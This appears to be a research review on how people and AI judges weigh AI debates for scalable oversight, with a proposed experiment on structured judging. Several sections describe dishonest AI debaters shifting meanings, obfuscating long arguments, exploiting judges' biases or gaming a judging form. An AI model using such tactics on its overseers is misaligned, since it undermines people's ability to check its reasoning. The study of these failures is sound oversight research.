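*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) comes closer to the question of how to judge a debate. The study used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of online arguments, formal debates, US Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. The main model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote arguments from each speaker's point of view. It then scored each argument and each link, and a program computed the verdict.

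Their system also used a "decision model", which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It supplied the starting score for the proposed outcome.

| How the verdict was reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek reads the debate and answers | 74.4% |
| Majority of five such answers | 76.4% |
| Decision model reads the debate and answers | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek sees the argument graph and answers | 75.1% |
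| Program computes from the graph, neutral start | 74.8% |
| Program computes from the graph, DeepSeek's starting score | 75.3% |
| Program computes from the graph, decision model's starting score | 78.4% |

The four-point gap between the top and bottom rows doesn't show that structure helps, because the decision model could reach 77.0% without any graph. When DeepSeek did every step, the graph added only about one point to its plain answer. Taking the majority of five plain answers did better than using the graph.

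Showing DeepSeek the graph worked less well than having a program calculate from it. DeepSeek saw the decision model's starting score along with the graph, but still did worse than the decision model alone. DeepSeek seems to have combined good information badly, as people did in the graffiti cases.

The graph helped when the decision model was unsure. Where the model's confidence was at least 80%, using the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The overall figures imply that in the remaining 900 or so cases, it corrected about 39 more errors than it introduced, a gain of roughly four percentage points. A developer might therefore use a graph only when the model is unsure. But the researchers found this pattern after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new debates.

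Building the graph from what the speakers said also mattered. The system from Freedman and colleagues, which writes its own arguments, got only about 65% on the same questions. Han and colleagues' system still got 72.4% after they removed its informative starting score and separate scores for links to make the two systems' scoring similar.

The main weakness of this test is that its answer key mostly records which side won. A judge who is good at predicting what will persuade an audience could be bad at noticing when a persuasive debater is wrong. In one debate, about whether sport should accept performance-enhancing drugs, the decision model gave the side in favour a 39% chance of gaining more audience support, and the graph raised this to 53%. That side did gain more support, so the system got the question right. About a quarter of the rise came from two rebuttals that questioned whether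 emotional anecdotes would persuade undecided voters. Without them, the figure would have been 49%, and the system would have picked the wrong side.

### Questions with known answers

Han and colleagues also tested factual claims, where the answer key does record what is true. The judge received passages retrieved from the web, some of which contradicted each other. With ten passages per question, the results were:

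| Set of claims | DeepSeek reads the passages | Program computes from a graph |
|---|---|---|
| CONFACT | 78.2% | 69.5% |
| AVeriTeC | 78.0% | 76.4% |
| DeepFact-Bench | 83.0% | 84.0% |

The kind of computed verdict that did best on the debates now did worse on two of the three sets, and much worse on one. The researchers used a slightly different formula and decision model here, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a method for predicting winners will also find the truth.

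A more modest use of the graph worked better. When two passages contradicted each other, the program let the more credible one attack the other and marked which passages survived. DeepSeek then received all the passages, with the marks and credibility scores, and chose the answer. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article beneath said that vomiting had caused the tear. DeepSeek answered incorrectly when given only the passages, but correctly when it also had the marks and scores.

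In most cases the program rejected no passage, so its marks gave DeepSeek no information. Han and colleagues therefore tried using the marks only when the program had rejected at least one passage. This improved accuracy in all six of their tests, by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

*ARGORA* (2026) reports more favourable results for a computed verdict. Three copies of GPT-4o mini act as experts, and a program scores a graph of their arguments. This system was more accurate than a direct answer on most of seven benchmarks, and also beat a majority vote that used a similar amount of computing. The main exception was a set of medical questions on which voting already did well. The graph tended to correct mistakes when the experts disagreed, which fits the finding that it helps most in close cases. But these experts were all trying to find the right answer, whereas debaters have to defend opposite answers.

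### Rubrics and requests for reasons

A rubric is a lighter kind of structure that gives the judge a list of criteria. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, wrote one for AI judges of policy debates. It covers whether debaters answer each other directly, how good their evidence and logic are, which arguments they fail to answer and how well they compare the two sides. The list is sensible, but they didn't compare it with free reading.

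A bad rubric can make an AI judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) tested rubrics on benchmarks including *JudgeBench*, a set of difficult questions for which an AI judge has to pick the better of two answers. It found that rubrics a model wrote from the question alone could lower accuracy, while rubrics refined by the researchers' system raised it. The criteria that matter may depend on how the two answers differ, which is hard to guess beforehand.

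*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that AI judges tend to change their standards from one pair of answers to the next, and that writing a single rubric for each question in advance made them much more consistent. A judge can still be consistently wrong, so a developer would need to check accuracy separately.

AI judges also make mistakes when applying a rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested them on detailed criteria for research reports and code. Even strong models made many errors, and weaker models were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Checking several criteria at once saved effort but reduced accuracy.

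Simply asking for reasons has a small effect. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had models rate 631 debate speeches that people had already rated. Requiring a justification brought most of the larger models' ratings slightly closer to the human ratings, but moved those of some smaller models further away. Some of the smaller models may have done worse only because they stopped giving their scores in the required format.

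*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tested structure in the debate itself by having two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with an ordinary debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This is the opposite of the pattern in the results above, which might suggest that structure suits stronger judges. Weak judges may benefit when somebody else does the structuring and struggle when they have to do it themselves, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

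### What may carry over to human judges

A formula that halves a claim's strength because of an irrelevant reply will do so whether a person or a model drew the graph. A vote is also a fair comparison for either kind of judge, and Carro and colleagues found that weighting votes by confidence was the best way to combine them, for AI judges as well as people.

The benefit of an informative starting score probably won't carry over as well to people. AI judges often know a lot about the subject before they read the debate, so discarding their first opinion makes their decisions less accurate. The people in Carro and colleagues' debates were right only 48% of the time beforehand. Starting them from a neutral score would not have reduced their accuracy on average, and it might have made them less attached to a wrong first answer.

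AI judges also have weaknesses that a procedure can easily address. Elasky and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, or because they wrote it themselves. Researchers can address the effect of position by asking the same model twice with the answers swapped, as Zhong and colleagues did. A person who has read a debate once can't read it afresh in the other order. People also tire, and scoring dozens of arguments and links would take them far longer than it takes a model.

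It might be more practical for a model to draw and score the graph and a person to correct it. The graph would need checking first. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, found that an AI reviewer caught nearly all structural faults, such as arguments that support each other in a circle. But it objected to almost one in ten correct graphs, and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same graph. They recommend using ordinary software to check the structure and leaving people the questions that nothing else can settle. Freedman and colleagues planned to test their system with people, which would help show whether a human judge can find the bad argument in a graph, rather than only correct it after someone points it out.

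## What changes when the evidence comes from two opponents trying to win?

In an AI debate, every line of the transcript comes from a system that was trying to win, whereas nobody chose the traits in the tribe exercise to make analysts pick the Dengo. Intelligence analysts face deception too, and Heuer told them to ask whether someone had planted the evidence behind their conclusion. But their files usually also contain reports from sources with no stake in which hypothesis the analyst prefers, and a debate judge rarely has such sources.

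### What an opponent does for the judge

The debaters supply at least two explicit hypotheses, and the experiments guarantee that one of them is right. Outside an experiment, both debaters could be wrong, so a matrix for real use should probably have a third column for "neither".

Opponents also have a reason to point out weak evidence. In the graffiti cases, people gave weight to informants they considered no better than a coin toss, and nobody was there to object. In a debate, the other side gains by explaining that a quotation would fit either answer. This gives the judge better evidence to enter in a matrix, but it also means the matrix adds less, because the opponent has already checked some of that evidence.

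The judge still has to notice the objection. A worksheet that puts each point beside its reply should help, and it would show a reviewer whether the judge overlooked a reply or found it weak. Without a worksheet, the reviewer has only the verdict and perhaps a short explanation.

A worksheet also shows which points went unanswered, but how much that matters depends on how often debaters leave true and false points unanswered. Suppose a debater leaves 10% of the opponent's false points unanswered and 70% of the true ones. The lack of an answer is then evidence that a point is true, with a likelihood ratio of 7. If a tight word limit changes those figures to 40% and 50%, the ratio is only 1.25, and a judge who treats every unanswered point as a concession would often be wrong.

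### Who fills the matrix?

Debaters choose what goes into the matrix. They usually have the same word limit and use most of it, so the number of points on each side is weak evidence of which answer is true. Counting inconsistent reports in an intelligence file isn't a good measure either, but it is less misleading because the analyst's opponents don't write half of the reports.

Nicholaos Jones objected that rankings from the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) can depend on how finely the analyst divides the evidence. This problem is more serious in a debate because the division is no longer arbitrary. Debaters with an interest in the result have already divided the evidence for the judge, by presenting one fact as three points or three facts as one.

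Heuer's analysts ask how well a report fits each hypothesis, whereas a debate judge should ask how easily a debater defending the wrong answer could have found equally good evidence. As debaters get better at searching a text, a line that fits an answer becomes weaker evidence for it (its likelihood ratio approaches one), even though it fits as well as before.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which both the debaters and the judges were human. Dishonest debaters were evasive, used ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, or made true claims that were misleading as a whole. A worksheet might help with some of this. A judge who writes down what a claim means when it first appears is more likely to notice if the meaning changes, and a judge who fills in a matrix has to consider how a true claim bears on both answers.

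Barnes and Christiano mostly changed the rules instead. To deal with ambiguity, they proposed cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. This is easy with an AI system but not with a person, and AISI notes that more recent human debate experiments, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, haven't used it.

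### One argument in three wordings

Suppose a judge starts with even odds between answers A and B. One argument favours A by 4 to 1. Another favours B by 2 to 1, but B's debater makes it three times in different words. The table shows the results if the judge counts this second argument once or three times. The last two columns use ACH scoring, with the stronger argument counting 2 points against B and the weaker one counting 1 point against A.

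| B's argument entered | Odds on A | ACH score for A | ACH score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Three times | 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2 | −3 | −2 |

The right odds are 2 to 1 for A, a probability of 67%. Counting the wordings separately gives 2 to 1 for B, which lowers A's probability to 33%. Both methods pick the wrong answer even though every individual rating was correct.

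Real restatements often add a little new information. Suppose the second wording includes a detail that is 1.2 times as probable under B as under A, given the first wording. The odds on A are then 4 / (2 × 1.2), or about 1.7 to 1. The new details together would have to favour B by 2 to 1 to produce a tie.

Analysts also have this problem when reports are copied from one another, and ACH didn't help people with it in the experiment on correlated cues. An analyst can sometimes trace two reports to different informants, but in a debate all the arguments on one side come from the same system. The opponent is often a copy of the same model, so the two debaters may also share a false belief that neither will challenge.

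*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a larger version of the problem. Suppose AI researchers produce ten papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident that the system is safe. The post argues that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

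A judge could reduce the problem by grouping arguments before rating them, putting two points together if one would fail were the other false. An argument map suits this better than a matrix, because it places points that depend on the same premise together under that premise, while a matrix gives each point its own row. Judges who read without a structured method may also give repeated arguments too much weight, so the problem may not be specific to matrices.

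### When no single step looks wrong

Grouping doesn't help with what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion, with a few errors, where neither debater knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Slightly adapted, it goes like this. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors, and cites a test that can show this without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and divides the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges:

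- The smaller factor isn't in the lower range.
- It isn't in the upper range either.

One of these claims is false. The honest debater would need to know roughly where the factor is to tell which one, and doing this repeatedly would amount to factoring the number. In the prime-counting debate from the first section, Bob could always say which half Alice had miscounted because the theory assumed that he had unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack.

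Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since the honest debater could explain why one argument is easy to check and the other isn't. They were more worried by the physics questions they had been studying, for which they could construct dishonest arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. In the past, people have also believed some false proofs for years.

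A matrix doesn't expose a long argument with a hidden error. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge checks 20 at random. There is a 98% chance that all 20 are correct, compared with 100% if the argument were sound. Finding no error therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.98, or about 1.02, and moves a judge who began at 50% to 50.5%. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the 20 checked steps would fit both the hypothesis that the argument is sound and the hypothesis that it contains a hidden error. Following Heuer's fourth step, the judge would delete them because they don't distinguish between the hypotheses, and only the debaters' conflicting assurances would remain.

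A map would at least show that the conclusion depends on many steps. But some honest arguments do too, and a judge who distrusted every long argument would reject them. Barnes and Christiano laid out less than half of an honest argument about one physics problem and already had around 30 claims. If a conclusion needs 30 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be 74% sure of the conclusion. At 96% per step, the judge should be only 29% sure. An ACH rating from −2 to +2 is too coarse to distinguish 96% from 99%.

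It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Three rounds of 100 words leave little room for a 1,000-step argument. Barnes and Christiano also say that obfuscation is less obviously useful in ordinary free-text debates, where dishonest debaters have easier options. Obfuscation matters more for debate's original purpose of letting people check reasoning that is too long for them to read.

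### Changing the rules of the debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address the problem by giving the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of them to examine further, and tries to profit from any error in Bob's estimate.
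4. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Under the older rules, Bob lost if he couldn't find the error. Here he only needs to give probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the correct ones. If she doesn't know where the error is either, her guesses about whether his estimates are too high or too low will be no better than chance. She then earns close to nothing on average when she lies, while an honest Alice can guarantee herself some minimum reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this without vastly more computing power than Alice.

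The guarantee for an honest Alice requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion rests on three independent claims, and Bob lowers his estimate for each from 90% to 85%:

| The conclusion needs | At 90% each | At 85% each |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims | 73% | 61% |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 94% |

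The second argument is stable and the first isn't. A proof that needs every step to be right is like the first, so an honest debater with such a proof might not be able to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but they leave open how often real questions have enough. They also ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent, which is the same problem as with the three wordings. If the three claims all came from one source, an argument that needs any two of them would have a probability of 90%, not 97%.

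This protocol changes the rules of the debate rather than how the judge reads it. The judge only rules on one small claim at the end, without having to weigh a long transcript, so a matrix or map would have little to organise. The protocol is closer to the original proposal than to the debates in most experiments, and AISI says it still needs to be tested with people.

### Errors that judges share

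Even a perfect set of rules depends on the judge's answer to the final question. AISI treats good human input and avoiding obfuscated arguments as separate requirements in its 2025 sketch of how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also from AISI, explains why. Asking more questions averages out a judge's random errors but not the systematic ones, and the debaters influence which questions the judge gets. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee that the honest side will usually win. Suppose people answer 1% of ordinary questions wrongly. If training leads debaters to make half of their debates depend on questions from that 1%, the judge will be wrong in half of the debates.

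AISI's proposed remedy is another rule change that lets Bob overrule the judge's answers, but only on a small share of all possible questions. Alice therefore has to find an argument that would survive a few wrong answers. A reader objected that the questions relevant to any one debate may be a tiny share of all questions, in which case Bob could overrule every answer that mattered. This seems a serious problem, at least if Bob can choose which answers to overrule after he knows what the debate is about.

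*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argued, according to Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues found some support for this among AI judges. When most judges on a panel of copies of one model shared a false belief, majority voting kept the error, and going from three judges to seven didn't help.

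There is now direct evidence that style can sway human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a known bias. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Because the study used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, the result shows that people are susceptible but doesn't measure how much style sways them in ordinary debates.

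People who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the style may have made them less easily swayed by it. But they identified the side after giving their verdicts, and people who have just rejected a side's case may be more likely to call it biased.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is only limited evidence of an order effect, because there were only four stories and the same side always spoke first in each. The comparison is therefore between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been easier.

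### Does a fixed procedure remove shared errors?

Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, though they haven't tested this. A worksheet could plausibly weaken the effect of style, because a judge who restates each argument in plain words removes much of its style. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues say this doesn't show that directing judges to such evidence would help.

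The nearest test of guidance for human overseers found no overall benefit. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and could check it online. Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them test its answer. They did no better overall than those without the list. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

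The experiment could reliably detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so a large benefit is unlikely. But the participants were checking a single adviser, which also gave them the guidance on how to check it. An opponent in a debate would have more reason to point out the weak spots.

A fixed procedure can also lead judges to make the same errors. Judges who read without one go wrong in different ways, which is partly why voting helps. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time. If a procedure raises each judge to 62% but makes them all go wrong on the same debates, a majority of three is right only 62% of the time, so the panel gets worse even though each judge improves. The experiment by Karvetski and colleagues gives some reason for concern, since averaging people's probabilities worked less well after they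 had used ACH.

Training could make this worse. If every judge uses the same score, debaters trained on the verdicts will tend to learn to produce whatever that score overrates. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* tested a related case with AI judges and images. With the judge held fixed, consultancy became less accurate as the AI agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed flat. An opponent may therefore partly protect a judge who always decides the same way. But debate barely beat combining the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image, and identifying images is very different from weighing arguments.

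Uniform errors do have the advantage of being easier to find and correct. AISI's proposal for tolerating errors is meant for mistakes whose location is unknown, and it leaves known ones to other methods. If a developer finds that judges using a worksheet give too much weight to unanswered points, changing the worksheet corrects all of them at once. With free readers, the developer would have to find and correct each person's habits separately. But the debaters will adapt to the new worksheet too, so the developer would have to keep checking the judges against questions with known answers throughout training.

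## What would a fair test with human judges look like?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave some human judges of AI debates a worksheet, matrix, map or scoring form and compared them with judges who read without one. The 507-person study by Carro and colleagues, the largest with human judges, had no group that used such an aid. A few experiments are similar enough to help in designing a test.

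### The nearest experiments

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. One group worked unaided, and nine others each saw a different selection of this output. One of the nine saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate.

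On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 69.3% of the time unaided and 73.3% when they saw only the search results and selected quotations. No other group clearly did better than people working unaided, and the evidence-only group also beat the debate group (p = .003). The experiment changed what people saw rather than how they weighed it, so it doesn't test structured judging. But it shows that an assistant's conclusions can undo the benefit of its evidence. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

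In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 18 people the reasoning of several AI models as a graph, a tally of votes or a debate transcript. People were about equally good at finding the key steps in all three formats (82%, 82% and 79%), but took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graph and 4.4 with the transcript. The study did not measure whether they also picked the right answer.

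Recchia and colleagues ran another experiment with 192 people, half of whom read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. Reading the arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy when GPT-4's own answer was wrong. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this, so a test with debate judges should count corrected errors and new errors separately.

The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* proposes something closer to a scoring form. Judges would rate the truth of each claim in a debate on a slider before choosing a winner. The post reports no results. The proposed study also couldn't show whether rating claims improves the verdict, because every judge would rate them.

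### Five groups reading the same debates

A fair test would use debates with known answers and randomly assign each judge to one of five groups. Judges would give an answer and their confidence in it before reading, and again at the end.

| Group | What the judge does with the transcript |
|---|---|
| Free reading | Reads it and decides |
| Explanation | Spends as long on it as the structured groups do, and writes why one answer is right and the other wrong |
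| Matrix | Lists the points made and rates how well each fits both answers |
| Map | Draws which claims support or attack which, including unstated premises |
| Likelihood ratings | Estimates how probable each point would be if each answer were right, for a formula to combine |

Comparing the explanation group with the free readers shows the combined effect of extra time and having to give reasons. AISI lists as an open question whether more time to reflect helps human raters, so this comparison is useful by itself.

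The explanation group is also the right baseline for the other three. If matrix judges beat free readers but not the explanation group, the matrix helped no more than the same amount of time with a blank text box. Comparing the matrix with the map shows whether judges do better by rating points one by one or by working out how the points depend on each other. Comparing it with the likelihood ratings shows whether replacing "fits" with a question about probability helps.

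### Which debates to use

The debates from Carro and colleagues would be a good start. The team has published its data, including 200 debates of at most 600 words each. In the main debate group, only 57.6% of people had the right answer after reading, which leaves much more room for improvement than the 88% accuracy Khan and colleagues found in their debates.

But low accuracy could also mean that the transcripts don't contain enough information to find the truth, in which case no procedure would help. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the tribe exercise. Their analysts' answers gave so little indication of which tribe was likelier that the experiment was less likely to detect a difference between the groups. Before the main test, a few strong readers should therefore judge the transcripts with unlimited time and no outside information. If they do no better than ordinary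 readers, the researchers need different debates. Experts should also check the answers, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without expert verification.

Each pair of statements should appear in both orders, so that an advantage from speaking first isn't mistaken for an advantage from being right. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project on how presentation sways judges, similarly moves the same advantage from one side of a debate to the other to see whether the winner changes.

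### Who fills in the form, and whose verdict counts?

In the main test, the judges should fill in the forms themselves. An AI-written list of points would save time and might stop judges from overlooking an argument, but only the structured groups would get it, so any gain could come from the list rather than the structure. A later test could give the same list to every group.

If an AI drafts the form, it should leave the ratings blank. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites Jain and colleagues' result, along with evidence that people rely too much on a model's answers when the model's confidence is low and human input is most needed.

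The test should record both the judge's verdict and the formula's. Take the debate about supersonic flight, and suppose a judge starts with 40% on the true answer, that the United States banned such flights. One debater cites Concorde and a ban in 1973. The judge thinks a debater would offer evidence this specific 60% of the time if the answer were right and 30% if it were wrong, a likelihood ratio of 2. The other debater replies that you can't ban something that doesn't exist. The judge thinks this reply has a 50% chance if there was a ban and a 60% chance if there wasn't, a ratio of 5/6. The formula gives:

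odds on a ban = 2/3 × 2 × 5/6 = 10/9, or a probability of 53%

The same judge might still say 45% when asked for an overall verdict. In that case the judge rated the evidence well enough but combined the ratings badly. The overall verdict can also be the better one, because a point can lose its context when rated separately. To keep the two verdicts independent, the judge should commit to an answer before seeing the formula's result.

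The researchers can also test scoring formulas without extra judges. They can use the matrix group's ratings to calculate both Heuer's score and one that counts supporting evidence as well.

### Training, time and homemade structure

In the experiment by Mandel and colleagues, only the group using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses had taken a course beforehand. If that group had done better, the course itself could have been the reason. In a debate test, every group should get a tutorial of the same length. The tutorial for the free readers and the explanation group could give general advice, such as checking whether each side has answered the other's best point.

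The researchers should record how long each judge takes, including the tutorial. They can run the structured groups in a small pilot and use the typical time as the minimum for the explanation group.

Some free readers will invent a structure, as most of the control analysts did when they drew their own matrices. Forbidding this would make free reading artificially bad. A fair test would instead give everyone the same notepad, keep what they write and ask them afterwards how they decided. Michael and colleagues asked their judges to describe their strategies. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations, so even free readers may have a rule of thumb.

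The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they started in, whether or not they followed its instructions. Otherwise the matrix group would consist only of people diligent enough to finish a matrix. Leaving out people who quit partway through would cause the same problem, but the researchers can count them as keeping the answer they gave before reading.

After the verdict, judges could also rate a sample of individual claims whose truth experts have checked. *Can we trust the judge?* suggests a measure from psychology called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to spot false claims from a general tendency to doubt:

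d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.1. A judge who accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones has the same d′, because this judge is more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones. The difference between suspicion and accuracy matters for the map group, because the argument maps that Wang and colleagues tested seemed to make people reject more wrong answers but also some right ones. Free readers must not rate the claims before giving a verdict, since that would be a structured procedure too.

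### How many judges?

Suppose 58% of judges in the explanation group pick the right answer, and we want to detect a rise to 68%. For an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level, the number of independent judgments per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 0.10² ≈ 360

Five groups would then need 1,800 people, if each person reads one debate. Detecting a rise of only five points, to 63%, would take about 1,500 people per group.

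The main analyst experiment had 25 people per group. With groups that small, a test that counted right and wrong verdicts would detect a rise in accuracy from 58% to 68% only about 11% of the time. Accuracy would have to rise to about 90% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The experiment's main scores measured the error in the analysts' probabilities, which is more informative than whether their verdicts were right, but the experiment could still miss a moderate effect.

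The test would also make three main comparisons, setting the matrix, map and likelihood groups each against the explanation group. Allowing for the extra chances of a false positive raises the required sample to about 480 people per group, or 2,400 in total. This is affordable. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues earned about $8.85 an hour. At that rate, paying 2,400 people for 45 minutes each would cost about $16,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees.

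Having each judge read several debates reduces the number of people but increases the number of judgments, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. The required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of debates per judge and ρ is the correlation between one judge's verdicts. With five debates each and a correlation of 0.1, the basic figure of 360 becomes about 500 judgments, from 100 people. The analysis would also have to allow for some transcripts being harder than others.

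Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate, so that one debate couldn't affect the verdict on another. That is the cleaner choice for the main test, but a developer who employs judges for months would also want to know how practice affects them. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the pool of participants gained experience. By then, showing participants the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything made them less accurate than they were unaided. A smaller follow-up should therefore bring some of the judges back for several sessions.

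### Debaters who know the procedure

The main test should use transcripts from debaters who knew nothing about the forms. All five groups then read the same arguments, so any difference comes from how they judge them. But this could overstate how well the structured groups would do in practice, because debaters who knew that judges were using a matrix might split one point into three to fill more rows.

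In a second test, the same AI model could write new debates after reading the judges' instructions and being told to win under them. Matrix judges and explanation judges would each read both the old and new debates. If the matrix's advantage shrinks on the new debates, the debaters have found a way to exploit the matrix. Detecting a ten-point change in the advantage would take about 720 judgments in each of the four combinations of judge and debate type, so this test is worth running only for a procedure that succeeds in the main test. Even then, instructing debaters to win is a weaker challenge than training them against the judges' verdicts.

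### What the results would mean

The results would favour structure if the matrix or map group clearly beat both the explanation group and a majority vote of free readers who took the same total time. If a matrix takes three times as long as free reading, and free readers are right 58% of the time, a majority vote of three would be right about 62% of the time. A matrix judge who is right 61% of the time would then be a worse use of people's time, even if the matrix really does improve on a single free reader's accuracy. To measure the accuracy of votes directly, the researchers could have three people in each group read each of 160 transcripts.

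The test would favor free reading if the structured groups did no better and the data ruled out a worthwhile gain. With 480 people per group, equal accuracy would rule out a gain of more than about six percentage points, but not a gain of three. If the explanation group matched the structured groups and beat the free readers, developers could simply give judges more time and ask for their reasons.

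The case for statistical combination alone would be strongest if votes among free readers matched or beat the structured judges, since voting needs no form. A formula could also beat the judges who supplied its ratings. Suppose that in the likelihood group the formula and the judge disagree in 100 of 480 cases, and the formula is right in 62 of them. The formula would then be five percentage points more accurate than the judges, a gain that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. In that case the form would be worth keeping to collect ratings, but the final decision should come from the formula.

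Whether a matrix helps could also depend on how many judges start out wrong. Suppose it raises final accuracy from 20% to 35% among judges whose first answer was wrong, and lowers it from 90% to 80% among those whose first answer was right. Overall accuracy then rises by 2.5 points if half of the judges start out wrong, but falls by 5 points if only a fifth do.
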